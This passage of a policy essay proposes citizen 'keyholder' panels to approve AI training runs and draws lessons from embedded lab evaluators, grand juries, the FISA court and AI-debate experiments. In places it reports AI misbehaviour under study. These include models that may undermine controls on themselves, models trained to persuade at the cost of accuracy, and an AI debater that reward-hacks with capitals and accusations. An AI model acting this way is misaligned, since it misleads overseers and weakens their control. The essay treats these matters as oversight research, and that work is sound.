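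Landemore and Tang recount that on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive pledged that the company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive made the same pledge within hours.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then a dangerous model might already have done damage inside the company. Apollo Research says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which testing the model does not reveal. Keyholders deciding on a new run would benefit from evaluators who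 had watched the previous one.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its work is therefore the closest to what keyholders would need. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

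According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. It can speak to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold information simply because a finding is unfavourable.

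thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the September pledge. The post quotes Apollo's rules on publication. If Apollo learns something by talking to an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

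This right to describe the gaps would be very useful to keyholders. They may not be able to judge Apollo's methods, but they can understand that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and they can refuse to sign until it explains why. They might also see more than the public does, since their dossier is confidential anyway and a passage that Apollo has to cut from its public report could stay in their copy. (Giving advisers access to secret material raises problems of its own.)

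Even with full access, outsiders can't repeat all of a developer's experiments. For one set of worst-case experiments, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and evidence instead of running their own tests, because few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure. The review was useful because the reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision, but reviewers can comment only on the experiments a developer chose to do.

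Landemore and Tang object that evaluators engaged by the labs judge models against thresholds the labs define, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fits that description well. OpenAI defines the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, so an evaluator who reports that a model is below the "Critical" level is applying the company's definition. An internal group recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, with a committee of the board overseeing them.

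But a keyholder scheme could fairly easily deal with the part of the objection about thresholds. An evaluator can measure how often a model succeeds at a cyberattack without deciding how often is too often. A legislature or the keyholders could set that limit, and the evaluator would report whether the model exceeded it. Evaluators also have some freedom already, since METR can choose what to investigate in one of its two assessments.

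It would be harder to stop the labs from hiring the evaluators. As long as labs decide who gets access, an evaluator who causes trouble may not get it again, and one who needs it for research has a reason to be tactful. The scheme could make access a condition of applying, so a developer who shut out an evaluator would get no signatures. It would still have to find enough qualified people who don't hope to work for a lab.

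### AI assistants as briefers

Keyholders with a few days to read 600 pages would be tempted to ask an AI system for help, and many would be used to doing so. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes Landemore's figure of a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026. If the scheme didn't provide an AI assistant, some keyholders might paste parts of a confidential dossier into a commercial one at home, which could reveal one developer's secrets to another.

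*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) suggests that AI tools could summarise technical documents in plain language during a session, check facts, and adjust an explanation to what a participant already knows. A keyholder who is embarrassed to ask a witness what a confidence interval is could ask an AI tool instead, as often as she needed. She could also ask it about the full file, which would make her less dependent on the secretariat's summary.

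Weinberg also warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and smooth over disagreement. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise a concern about one neighbourhood, a tool may fold them into a general category or drop them. Many of his examples are hypothetical and involve thousands of public comments, so the analogy with a dossier is loose. But a summary of a dossier could similarly lose the only serious objection if it were in a ten-page dissent report. Adjusted explanations are also risky because keyholders who receive different background material may argue from different facts.

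The experimental evidence on AI summaries is more favourable. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), reports a study with more than 5,000 participants in which small groups in Britain discussed political questions. A language model wrote statements of each group's common view from its members' opinions, then revised them in response to members' criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the revised statements took dissenting views into account. But participants could tell when a statement misrepresented them because they knew their own opinions, whereas a keyholder who hasn't read the dossier can't tell what a summary has left out.

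Tessler and several of his colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, which sells AI models. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that AI labs also fund research on AI and democracy. These ties give keyholders another reason to ask who funded a reassuring result, though they don't make the findings wrong.

AI systems can also change people's minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, mainly by getting them to put more information in their answers. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is awkward for keyholders because they would hope to get answers full of facts from a good briefer.

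An honest assistant might influence keyholders much less than the experiments suggest, because the researchers set out to make their systems persuasive and keyholders would ask theirs to explain. But keyholders couldn't easily tell from a conversation whether a company had trained its assistant to favour approval. The assistant could also favour approval without anyone intending it, for example if its training taught it to describe AI risks in the company's terms. The developer's safety file might not help either. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle persuasion risks outside that framework, through rules on how its models behave and on the use of its products in political campaigns.

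The applicant's own model is clearly the wrong assistant for reading its dossier. A rival's model has the opposite problem because the rival might gain from a refusal, although the rival might also prefer lenient treatment that it could later cite for its own runs. The secretariat could run a model on its own computers using publicly available weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This would keep the dossier confidential and prevent the model's maker from changing the model without notice, but any bias already in the weights would remain. If all nine keyholders used the same assistant, its mistakes would reach all of them, just as a mistake in a shared summary would.

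Using an assistant to find things in the dossier is much safer than using it to decide what matters. If a keyholder asks where the dossier mentions tests that the developer didn't finish, she can check the pages the assistant cites. But if she asks for the five main risks, she has to read the rest of the dossier to learn whether the assistant left out another important one. Before a panel uses the tool, the secretariat could test it on old dossiers in which experts have already marked the important objections, and count how many its summaries include. Weinberg recommends a similar test, which would disqualify a tool that omits more dissenting views than human summarisers do.

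## What grand juries and surveillance courts show about hearing one side

The dossier starts out as the developer's case for its own run, even if someone else summarises it. We can learn little from citizens' assemblies about how people handle such a file, because nobody applies to an assembly for permission. Two American institutions are closer to keyholders in this respect. Grand juries decide whether federal prosecutors may charge people with serious crimes, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may secretly monitor suspected foreign agents. Both approve or reject one application after another and normally hear only the applicant.

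Grand juries and surveillance courts have approved almost everything brought to them. This could reflect deference, but a careful panel would also approve nearly everything if applicants brought it only strong cases. Grand jurors are ordinary citizens and the surveillance court's members are experienced judges, so high approval rates aren't limited to laypeople.

### Ordinary citizens and a prosecutor

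The US government can't try someone for a federal felony unless a grand jury formally charges, or indicts, them or they give up that right. Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries* explains that a court summons 16 to 23 local people, who meet in secret several times a month, sometimes for years. They decide only whether there is probable cause to believe the suspect committed the crime, which is a much lower standard than a trial jury uses to decide guilt. Indicting takes 12 votes however many jurors attend, so blocking a charge takes five refusals when 16 are present and 12 when 23 are.

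In a grand jury, the prosecutor does most of the work that the developer, the secretariat and the witnesses would share in serving keyholders. He drafts the charge, chooses the evidence, questions the witnesses and advises the jurors on the law. No judge or defence lawyer is in the room. Jurors can question the witnesses, but John E. Jones III, a former federal judge interviewed in Salon's *Unprecedented* (2026), says prosecutors typically present only as much evidence as they need for probable cause. Grand jurors may also hear hearsay that a trial jury could not, according to Lawfare, such as an agent repeating what somebody else told him. In *United States v. Williams* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors have no legal duty to show a grand jury evidence in the suspect's favour, although Justice Department policy is to present it if it is substantial.

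Grand juries also work fast. In the 2024 fiscal year they indicted just under 50,000 people, almost two for every hour they sat. Keyholders with a few days per dossier would have far more time for each decision, but they would need it because a training run takes much more explaining than a drug charge.

The government last published figures on refusals for the 2016 fiscal year. *Federal Justice Statistics, 2016* (Motivans, 2020) reports that prosecutors dropped cases against six suspects that year because a grand jury had refused to indict. Grand juries did indict 55,227 people, according to Pew Research Center, so there was about one refusal for every 9,200 indictments. This is a fairer comparison than the one news reports often make, between the six and the more than 150,000 suspects whom prosecutors investigated. Most of those suspects probably never came before a grand jury, since magistrates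 disposed of 37% of the cases that ended that year and prosecutors declined to pursue another 16%.

The figure of six is also an undercount. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One*, notes that the official figures included a refusal only if prosecutors then brought no charges, so they would have missed cases in which a second grand jury indicted or prosecutors charged a lesser offence that needs no grand jury. But even with ten times as many refusals, the approval rate would have been about 99.9%. Other years were similar, with an average of 15 official refusals a year from 2007 to 2016. The highest number was 23, in 2007, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026). Jones can't recall any refusals in almost 20 years as a judge.

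### When grand juries began to refuse

Then refusals became much more common. Salky, writing for an association of defence lawyers, found 13 cases between January 2025 and January 2026 in which a federal grand jury had refused at least one charge. Nine were in Washington, two in Virginia and two in northern Illinois. By July 2026, Just Security's *Zero Evidence* had counted at least 18 refusals. Many of the cases involved alleged assaults on federal officers during immigration raids or the Trump administration's crackdown on crime in Washington, including one case against a man who had thrown a sandwich at an officer.

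Other cases involved the president's opponents. In February 2026, prosecutors tried to indict six Democratic lawmakers who had told soldiers in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. None of the grand jurors voted to indict, according to Political Wire's *No Grand Jurors Voted to Indict 6 Democratic Lawmakers* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026) reports that in late October a Washington grand jury refused to indict a former aide who had testified to Congress against Trump. Three days later, grand jurors there rejected a charge of voting in two places, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026).

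Nobody knows the full number of refusals, because courts may keep them secret. In Los Angeles, prosecutors filed at least 38 felony cases over protests in June 2025 and reportedly obtained only seven indictments. But Salky could not confirm any refusals in the court records there. Courts in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors to tell a judge about every refusal.

Lawyers disagree about why grand juries have refused to indict. iNFOnews' *More rebukes for prosecutors* quotes a Washington public defender who blamed "weak cases" that didn't belong in federal court. Jeanine Pirro, the city's chief federal prosecutor, blamed one refusal on "a politicized jury." Washington Examiner's *Pirro faces grand jury problem as DC residents refuse to indict* reports concern about jury nullification, in which jurors reject a charge for reasons other than the evidence. Chapman's *Blanche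 brushing off bungled plan to indict Dems outrages ex-prosecutor* reports Attorney General Todd Blanche's remark that refusals happen regularly under any administration. The official figures make that hard to believe, at least for refusals on this scale.

Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a law firm's alert, attributes the near-perfect approval rate to prosecutors' own screening, an explanation that matters more for keyholders. Prosecutors used to drop weak cases before any juror saw them. When the Justice Department weakened its internal review of politically sensitive cases, grand juries started seeing cases that prosecutors would once have dropped, and refused to indict in some of them. The 2016 figures fit this account, since prosecutors declined to pursue 16,469 suspects for lack of evidence, more than 2,700 times the number grand juries refused to indict.

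Trial verdicts give some evidence on whether the cases were weak or the grand jurors were acting on their politics. Salky lists 13 trials of people charged with assaulting or interfering with officers enforcing immigration law, and juries acquitted in ten, compared with an acquittal rate of about 12% in federal trials generally. Trial jurors hear a defence, so their verdicts suggest that many of the cases were weak. These jurors might share the grand jurors' politics, but some of the acquittals came from Kentucky and Florida, where hostility to the administration is a less likely explanation. Grand juries had approved the charges against four of the ten acquitted defendants, but this doesn't prove those grand juries wrong, since a conviction requires much stronger proof than an indictment.

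The refusals show that ordinary people can say no to an official who chooses all the evidence and faces no opponent. But these jurors had help that keyholders would lack. Video of the sandwich incident had gone viral and the lawmakers had published their own video, so some jurors may well have known the facts before the prosecutor spoke. They could also judge from everyday experience how serious it is to throw a sandwich at someone.

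### What a determined applicant can do

A grand jury's refusal isn't always final. One grand jury indicted New York's attorney general, Letitia James, but a judge dismissed the indictment because the prosecutor held her post unlawfully. Two more grand juries then refused to indict James on much the same case. An applicant that can go to a new panel after each refusal will sometimes get approval just by trying again.

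Just Security describes a worse example from Illinois, where prosecutors wanted to indict six people over a protest outside an immigration facility. Grand jurors refused to indict after the first presentation, and the second broke off early. The third produced an indictment, after a prosecutor had vouched for the case, excused a juror who disagreed, and communicated with jurors outside the room. When a judge ordered the prosecution to hand over full transcripts, the government dropped the case. In Wyoming, three judges dismissed nine indictments because the chief federal prosecutor had called defendants "murderers" in front of the grand jurors and told the jurors that indicting wouldn't take long.

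In both places, judges could discover the pressure because a court reporter had recorded what prosecutors said. Without a record of keyholders' briefings, nobody could later tell whether the briefers had explained a run fairly or pushed for approval. A scheme could also require a developer who resubmits a refused run to bring it to the same keyholders and list what has changed since the refusal.

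Applicants may also avoid the panel altogether. In October 2026, prosecutors in Washington charged two former FBI officials without going to a grand jury first, so a judge, Zia Faruqui, had to hold a hearing on whether there was probable cause. He found none. *U.S. federal judge describes and exposes President Trump's utter incompetence* (Zuesse, 2026) reposts part of the opinion, in which Faruqui wrote that the government was afraid of the grand jury, which had refused more cases in the past year than in the previous ten years combined. A developer that feared the keyholders might similarly split a run into pieces too small to need signatures, or train in another country. The keyholders' approval rate would then stay high because they would never see the hardest cases.

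### Professional judges who hear only the government

If grand jurors approve too much, the cause could be their lack of training or the one-sided evidence. The surveillance court helps separate these causes because it also hears one side, but judges rather than laypeople decide.

Congress created the court in 1978. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 members from among sitting federal judges, for terms of up to seven years, and normally one judge decides each application. To monitor an individual, the government must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. The judge can question officials and has a small staff of lawyers, but the target doesn't know about the application and so can't dispute it. (Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint outside advocates, mainly for new legal questions.)

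Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received roughly 34,000 applications for surveillance or searches and rejected about a dozen. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2013 that the government usually sends a draft about a week before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers examine the draft and raise problems, and the judge may signal that he is unlikely to approve it. Officials can then add evidence, ask for less, or withdraw. Walton reported that over three months in 2013, 24.4% of applications changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. The yearly count of approvals and denials had shown almost none of this review.

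The Administrative Office of the US Courts has since published fuller figures, which cover several kinds of surveillance request. It counts an application as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the court would not approve it as submitted.

| Year | Applications | Approved unchanged | Approved with changes | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 |
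| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 |

In 2017, the court denied fewer than 2% of applications outright but refused to approve 29% exactly as the government had asked. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the court much more compliant than a reader who saw only the second. Neither figure shows how much the changes mattered, because shortening an order by a few weeks and removing half its targets each count as one modification.

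### Four judges and the Carter Page applications

The court's scrutiny is real, but it failed badly in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. The government applied four times to monitor him between October 2016 and June 2017, and a different judge approved each application.

*Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation* (2019), by the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, seven of them in the first. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency for several years and had told that agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former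 British intelligence officer, and overstated how much of his earlier reporting had been confirmed. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave FBI staff an account that cast doubt on the reports, but the later applications left those doubts out. Before the last application, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

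Horowitz found no evidence that the agents on the case had left things out deliberately, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. He declined to guess whether correct applications would have changed the decision. The Justice Department later conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two applications.

This doesn't prove that the judges deferred. They may have checked everything in front of them and been ready to refuse a weak application. But reading an application carefully doesn't reveal a document that the applicant left out, and asking officials for more only helps if they answer fully. Laypeople might have done worse, but the case shows that one-sided evidence alone can mislead a decision-maker who has legal training, experience, staff and the power to ask questions.

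Having four judges didn't help much, because they all relied on the same investigators, as keyholders who share one briefing would. The renewals may have been even more vulnerable, since a colleague's earlier approval gives a judge some reason to think the surveillance is sound. A developer that returned for a second signature halfway through a run would have the same advantage.

Page's case was unusual, and investigators picked it because of the political controversy, so it can't show how often the court is misled. Horowitz's office then looked at 29 other applications, for which the FBI should have kept files supporting each factual claim. It reported in March 2020 that the FBI could not find four of the files, and that the other 25 applications all had apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. The Justice Department later said that it had found only two material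 errors in the 29 applications, and that neither undermined the case for surveillance. This is partly reassuring, but comparing an application with its supporting file is much better at catching unsupported claims than omitted facts, and omissions did much to mislead the court in Page's case.

### Why a high approval rate proves so little

Suppose a share *w* of the applications that reach a panel are weak and should fail. The panel refuses a weak application with probability *d* and a sound one with probability *f*. Then

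refusal rate = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

A panel's approval rate depends on how good the applications are as well as on how carefully the panel checks them. Suppose a panel never refuses a sound application and approves 990 out of 1,000. It might have received ten weak applications and refused them all, or it might have received 200 weak ones, refused ten and approved the other 190.

The two are also connected. If a panel is strict, applicants learn to hold back weak applications or repair them first, so a strict panel can end up rejecting very few. If a panel approves everything, applicants have no reason to take that trouble. But applicants may also screen their cases for reasons unrelated to the panel. Prosecutors have to prove a charge at trial, beyond reasonable doubt and against a defence lawyer. Before 2025, they may have screened cases carefully more because of the trial jury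 than the grand jury, in which case the grand jury's approvals are weak evidence of how closely it examined them.

To tell these explanations apart, somebody has to measure *w* or *d* separately. An auditor with access to the applicant's own files can take a random sample of approved applications and count how many should have failed, as Horowitz's office began to do. A sudden change in the applicants' standards also helps. If a panel is paying attention, its refusals should rise when worse applications start to arrive, as grand juries' did in 2025. This suggests that at least some earlier grand juries would have refused weak cases if they had seen them, although it can't tell us how many weak cases recent grand juries have let through. (Giving a panel applications with known flaws would measure *d* directly.)

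A record of drafts would show how much scrutiny takes place before the vote. For keyholders, it should also show who asked for each change. If the secretariat sent back a third of all dossiers and the keyholders signed everything it passed on, the staff would be giving the developer real scrutiny, but the keyholders might still be deferring completely. Walton's 24.4% is ambiguous in the same way because the court's lawyers do much of the early checking, although those lawyers at least work for the judges.

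### How training runs differ

A wrong approval could be harder to correct for a training run than for an indictment or a surveillance order. A person whom a grand jury wrongly indicts may suffer badly but still gets a trial, and a surveillance order on an American expires after about 90 days unless a judge renews it. A dangerous model could do harm before anyone had a chance to correct the decision, and thieves could copy it. A developer also doesn't expect an opponent to test its claims in public, as a prosecutor does at trial. It would have other reasons to be careful, such as the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but prosecutors' habit of dropping weak cases is a poor guide to what a company would do with a valuable run.

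Grand jurors and judges also mostly assess what someone has already done, while keyholders would assess a forecast. Even auditors with full access to the developer's files might therefore be unable to tell whether an approval had been a mistake. They could still establish whether the developer had left out a test result it had at the time. The Page case suggests that this is more important to check, and auditors can do so without predicting how capable the model will become.

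Finally, grand juries indict tens of thousands of people a year, while keyholders might see only a handful of runs. Approving the first ten would be weak evidence that they were a rubber stamp, though critics would probably call them one. A panel with a 20% chance of refusing each run would still approve ten in a row about 11% of the time, and even a strict panel might approve all ten if developers had held back their riskiest plans.

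## Briefings by opposing sides

Four judges considered the surveillance of Carter Page, and nobody who appeared before them had a reason to mention what the FBI had left out. A keyholder scheme could give someone that reason by having an opponent argue against each training run. In this kind of adversarial briefing, each side presents a case and questions the other's, as lawyers do at a trial. The keyholders would still have to choose between two accounts they can't check themselves, so the format helps only if people can learn from a debate over a question they couldn't have settled alone.

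### What the keyholders would hear

The briefing for one training run might take four days. Beforehand, the developer's team writes ten pages in favour of approval, an opposing team writes ten in favour of refusal, and the two exchange drafts. On the first day, the keyholders read both cases and hear both teams. On the second, each team questions the other's witnesses. On the third, both teams must answer the keyholders' own questions. Meanwhile, a technical expert from each side helps draft a joint statement of the facts they agree on, the facts they dispute, and the reason for each dispute. The keyholders spend the last day alone with that statement and then vote.

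The statement might record that both sides accept the developer's figure for computing power but disagree about how well an earlier model's test results predict the new model's behaviour. This would take some power from the secretariat, because each team would object to a summary that left out its best point. But the secretariat would still set the timetable, and somebody would have to choose the opposing team.

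### Why an opponent might help

A developer that could pick one of METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would quote 11 hours, while an opponent would quote 270 hours. Keyholders who heard both figures would know to ask why they differed, even if they didn't know how to measure a time horizon.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when this kind of rivalry should succeed. If the two sides want opposite decisions, a fact that one side would like to hide is usually one that the other would like to reveal, so even a naive decision-maker may hear everything that matters. But both sides have to know the facts, and neither can be free to invent them. It is fairly easy to prevent invention, for example by letting an auditor check any document that a team quotes, but much harder to make sure both sides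 know the facts when the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

Hearing from opposing sides also lets keyholders judge how the experts respond to each other, as well as the facts. Goldman pointed out that a novice can sometimes tell which of two experts is answering the other's points.

### Citizens who question both campaigns

In 2010, Oregon began having opposing sides brief ordinary citizens. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 citizens spend four or five days on one ballot measure, a proposed law that voters accept or reject directly. They question campaigners for and against it, hear from experts, and write a statement of the key findings and the arguments on each side. Oregon has printed these statements in the official pamphlet it mails to voters.

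The reviews resemble the keyholders' task in length and in considering a single proposal, but the citizens only advise. Another difference is that anyone can read the proposed law, so campaigners on both sides can prepare equally well, at least in principle.

Members of these panels think they learn a lot. Researchers surveyed 318 panel members from 15 reviews held in Oregon and elsewhere between 2010 and 2018. When asked whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision, members answered 4.65 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.83 in the five-day reviews and 4.57 in the shorter ones. Members of the five-day reviews also reported larger changes of opinion. But all the five-day reviews took place in Oregon in 2010 and 2012, so something other than the extra day may explain these differences.

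The quality of the campaigners probably matters too. Levine's *the verdict on the Massachusetts Citizens Initiative Review* quotes an evaluation of a 2016 panel on legalising marijuana, which credited "strong teams of advocates and experts" with providing good information.

Participants also seem to have found the reviews free of bias, according to a Communication Currents article by the researchers who evaluated the 2010 reviews. The researchers gave both of that year's panels a B+ for learning basic information about the issue, but a B− and a B for examining the underlying values. The lower grades are a little worrying for keyholders, whose best claim to a vote is that they can judge values. Campaigners rebutting each other's figures may leave less time for discussing how much risk is acceptable.

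Ratings of bias also can't account for facts that neither side presented. Oregon's reviews grew out of the citizens' jury, a format that the Jefferson Center developed. According to the center's *bias evaluation*, jurors rated how satisfied they were that its staff and volunteers had run the project in an unbiased way. Jurors can base that rating only on what they notice, such as a moderator who keeps interrupting one side. People who say they have learned enough can't take the missing facts into account either.

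### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a similar method for settling technical disputes, first published in 1967. Experts who disagreed would argue before a panel of scientists from other fields, which would rule only on the facts. Mazur (1993), who independently proposed much the same thing, gives an insider's history in *The Science Court*. In Mazur's version, the judges might decide whether a given amount of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, but they would have no special standing to say how many cancers society should accept in exchange for electricity. Keyholders would make that second kind of judgment about training runs.

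A task force under President Ford refined the plan, about 250 people attended a conference on it in 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of the major American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. But after Jimmy Carter became president, his science advisers had other priorities, and the full trial never took place. The nickname "science court" also hurt the plan, because it suggested an authority that would dictate the truth. Mazur thinks demand faded later as protest groups turned into professional lobbies and technical disputes began to look more orderly, though he doubts that the disputes were reaching better outcomes.

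Mazur and Kantrowitz ran a few small trials at universities. In one, Mazur refereed a dispute between scientists over whether high-voltage power lines were dangerous. The scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed it directly. Mazur asked those who feared the lines to list their factual claims, then passed the list to their opponents, who called it vague and untestable. After a revision, the opponents mostly accepted it as a fair statement of what was in dispute.

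Across these trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Nobody could settle the remaining disputes, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur therefore concluded that the court could do without its judges, and that the lists of agreed and disputed facts were its most useful product. He was assessing his own idea from a few informal exercises, but the power-line case is a good argument for including a joint statement in the keyholders' briefing. If the two sides agree in it that nobody knows whether a model will develop some dangerous ability, the keyholders can still decide whether to start a run without knowing.

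Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. A developer that needed five signatures would have to take part either way.

### Experiments with a known right answer

We can't tell from Oregon's reviews or the science court whether people reach more accurate conclusions after hearing two sides, because nobody had the correct answers to check those conclusions against. Researchers who study how people could supervise more knowledgeable AI systems have run experiments in which the correct answers are known.

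*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave judges a hard question about a science-fiction story they had not read, with two possible answers. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could reveal short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, judges in other sessions questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters included members of New York University's debate team, and some sessions used GPT-4 instead of people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, but AI models did all the arguing.

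Later experiments used questions closer to real controversies. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) asked about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Their participants all talked to an AI model they knew was usually right, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

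| Experiment | Correct with one adviser | Correct after hearing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | 49% | 58% |

The gain of about ten points in three of the rows is encouraging, and the way single advisers misled judges fits the theory about rivalry. When a human adviser in the first experiment argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. In about half of the one-adviser sessions that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent who had read the story could quote that evidence. Debates were also about a third shorter, which would matter to keyholders with only a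 few days.

But comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time makes debate look better than it should, since few real briefers are that bad. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the model's answer was right for three questions out of four. Participants who read both arguments were not significantly more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were slightly worse. They moved less towards the model's answer. They did better than the other group when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Across both groups, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have scored higher by always accepting the model's answer.

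Hearing both sides therefore helps when the main briefer is misleading but has some downside when the briefer is right. Keyholders might still want it, because wrongly approving a dangerous run could do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, while a single adviser made no difference. But guessing would score 50%, so some judges may have lost a false belief without gaining a true one. The group with one adviser started at 51%, so it had no such easy improvement to make. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

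Discussion did not help either. When Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate for three to ten minutes afterwards, accuracy stayed at about 62%. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65%. These discussions were very short, but keyholders could protect their independent judgments by writing down a provisional vote before they talk.

Experiments in which AI models do the judging are a looser analogy, but one suggests when a critic is useful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once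 the critic had spoken. Keyholders could likewise check less and defer to the opponent instead of the developer.

### False balance

Even if 95 of 100 experts think a run is safe, a briefing with one speaker from each side can make expert opinion look evenly divided. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). His participants saw how many experts held each view, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts, even though they had the numbers too.

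The joint statement could report how many specialists hold each view and whether they reached it independently, though Koehler's result suggests that this would help only partly. The rules could also let the opposing team concede facts. The team could then accept the experts' estimate of the risk and argue only that the risk is too high. Experts have no consensus on that question, so there would be none to misrepresent. Requiring the team to dispute everything would produce much more false balance than letting it choose what to dispute.

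### Unequal teams and persuasive speakers

The developer would have more money, staff and practice than its opponent. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that parties who go to court repeatedly have an advantage over those who go once, because they learn what works and can try to shape the rules. A developer would return to the keyholders with every new model. An opposing team that served for several years could build up the same experience, and a fee on training runs could fund the team. A 0.2% fee on a billion-dollar run would raise two million dollars.

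Funding both sides equally would not guarantee that they were equally skilled. In the 2023 experiment, the debater arguing for the correct answer had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, even though the debaters were trained and could read the whole story.

In debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges became more accurate as the AI debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. With a single AI adviser, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. This supports having an opponent, but the debaters could quote a text that settled the question. Forecasts about a new model rarely have such a text, so skill at persuasion might matter more there than being right.

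*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is less reassuring. In conversations with one AI model, people who began with little confidence were as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the right answer, as most keyholders would not be. Briefers can also use style to persuade. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained AI debaters to win over an AI judge, one debater used bold type, capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. Keyholders could ask for plain written answers of equal length, with a reference to the dossier for each factual claim. This would limit showmanship, though a good writer would keep some advantage.

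### Experts who drift towards their own side

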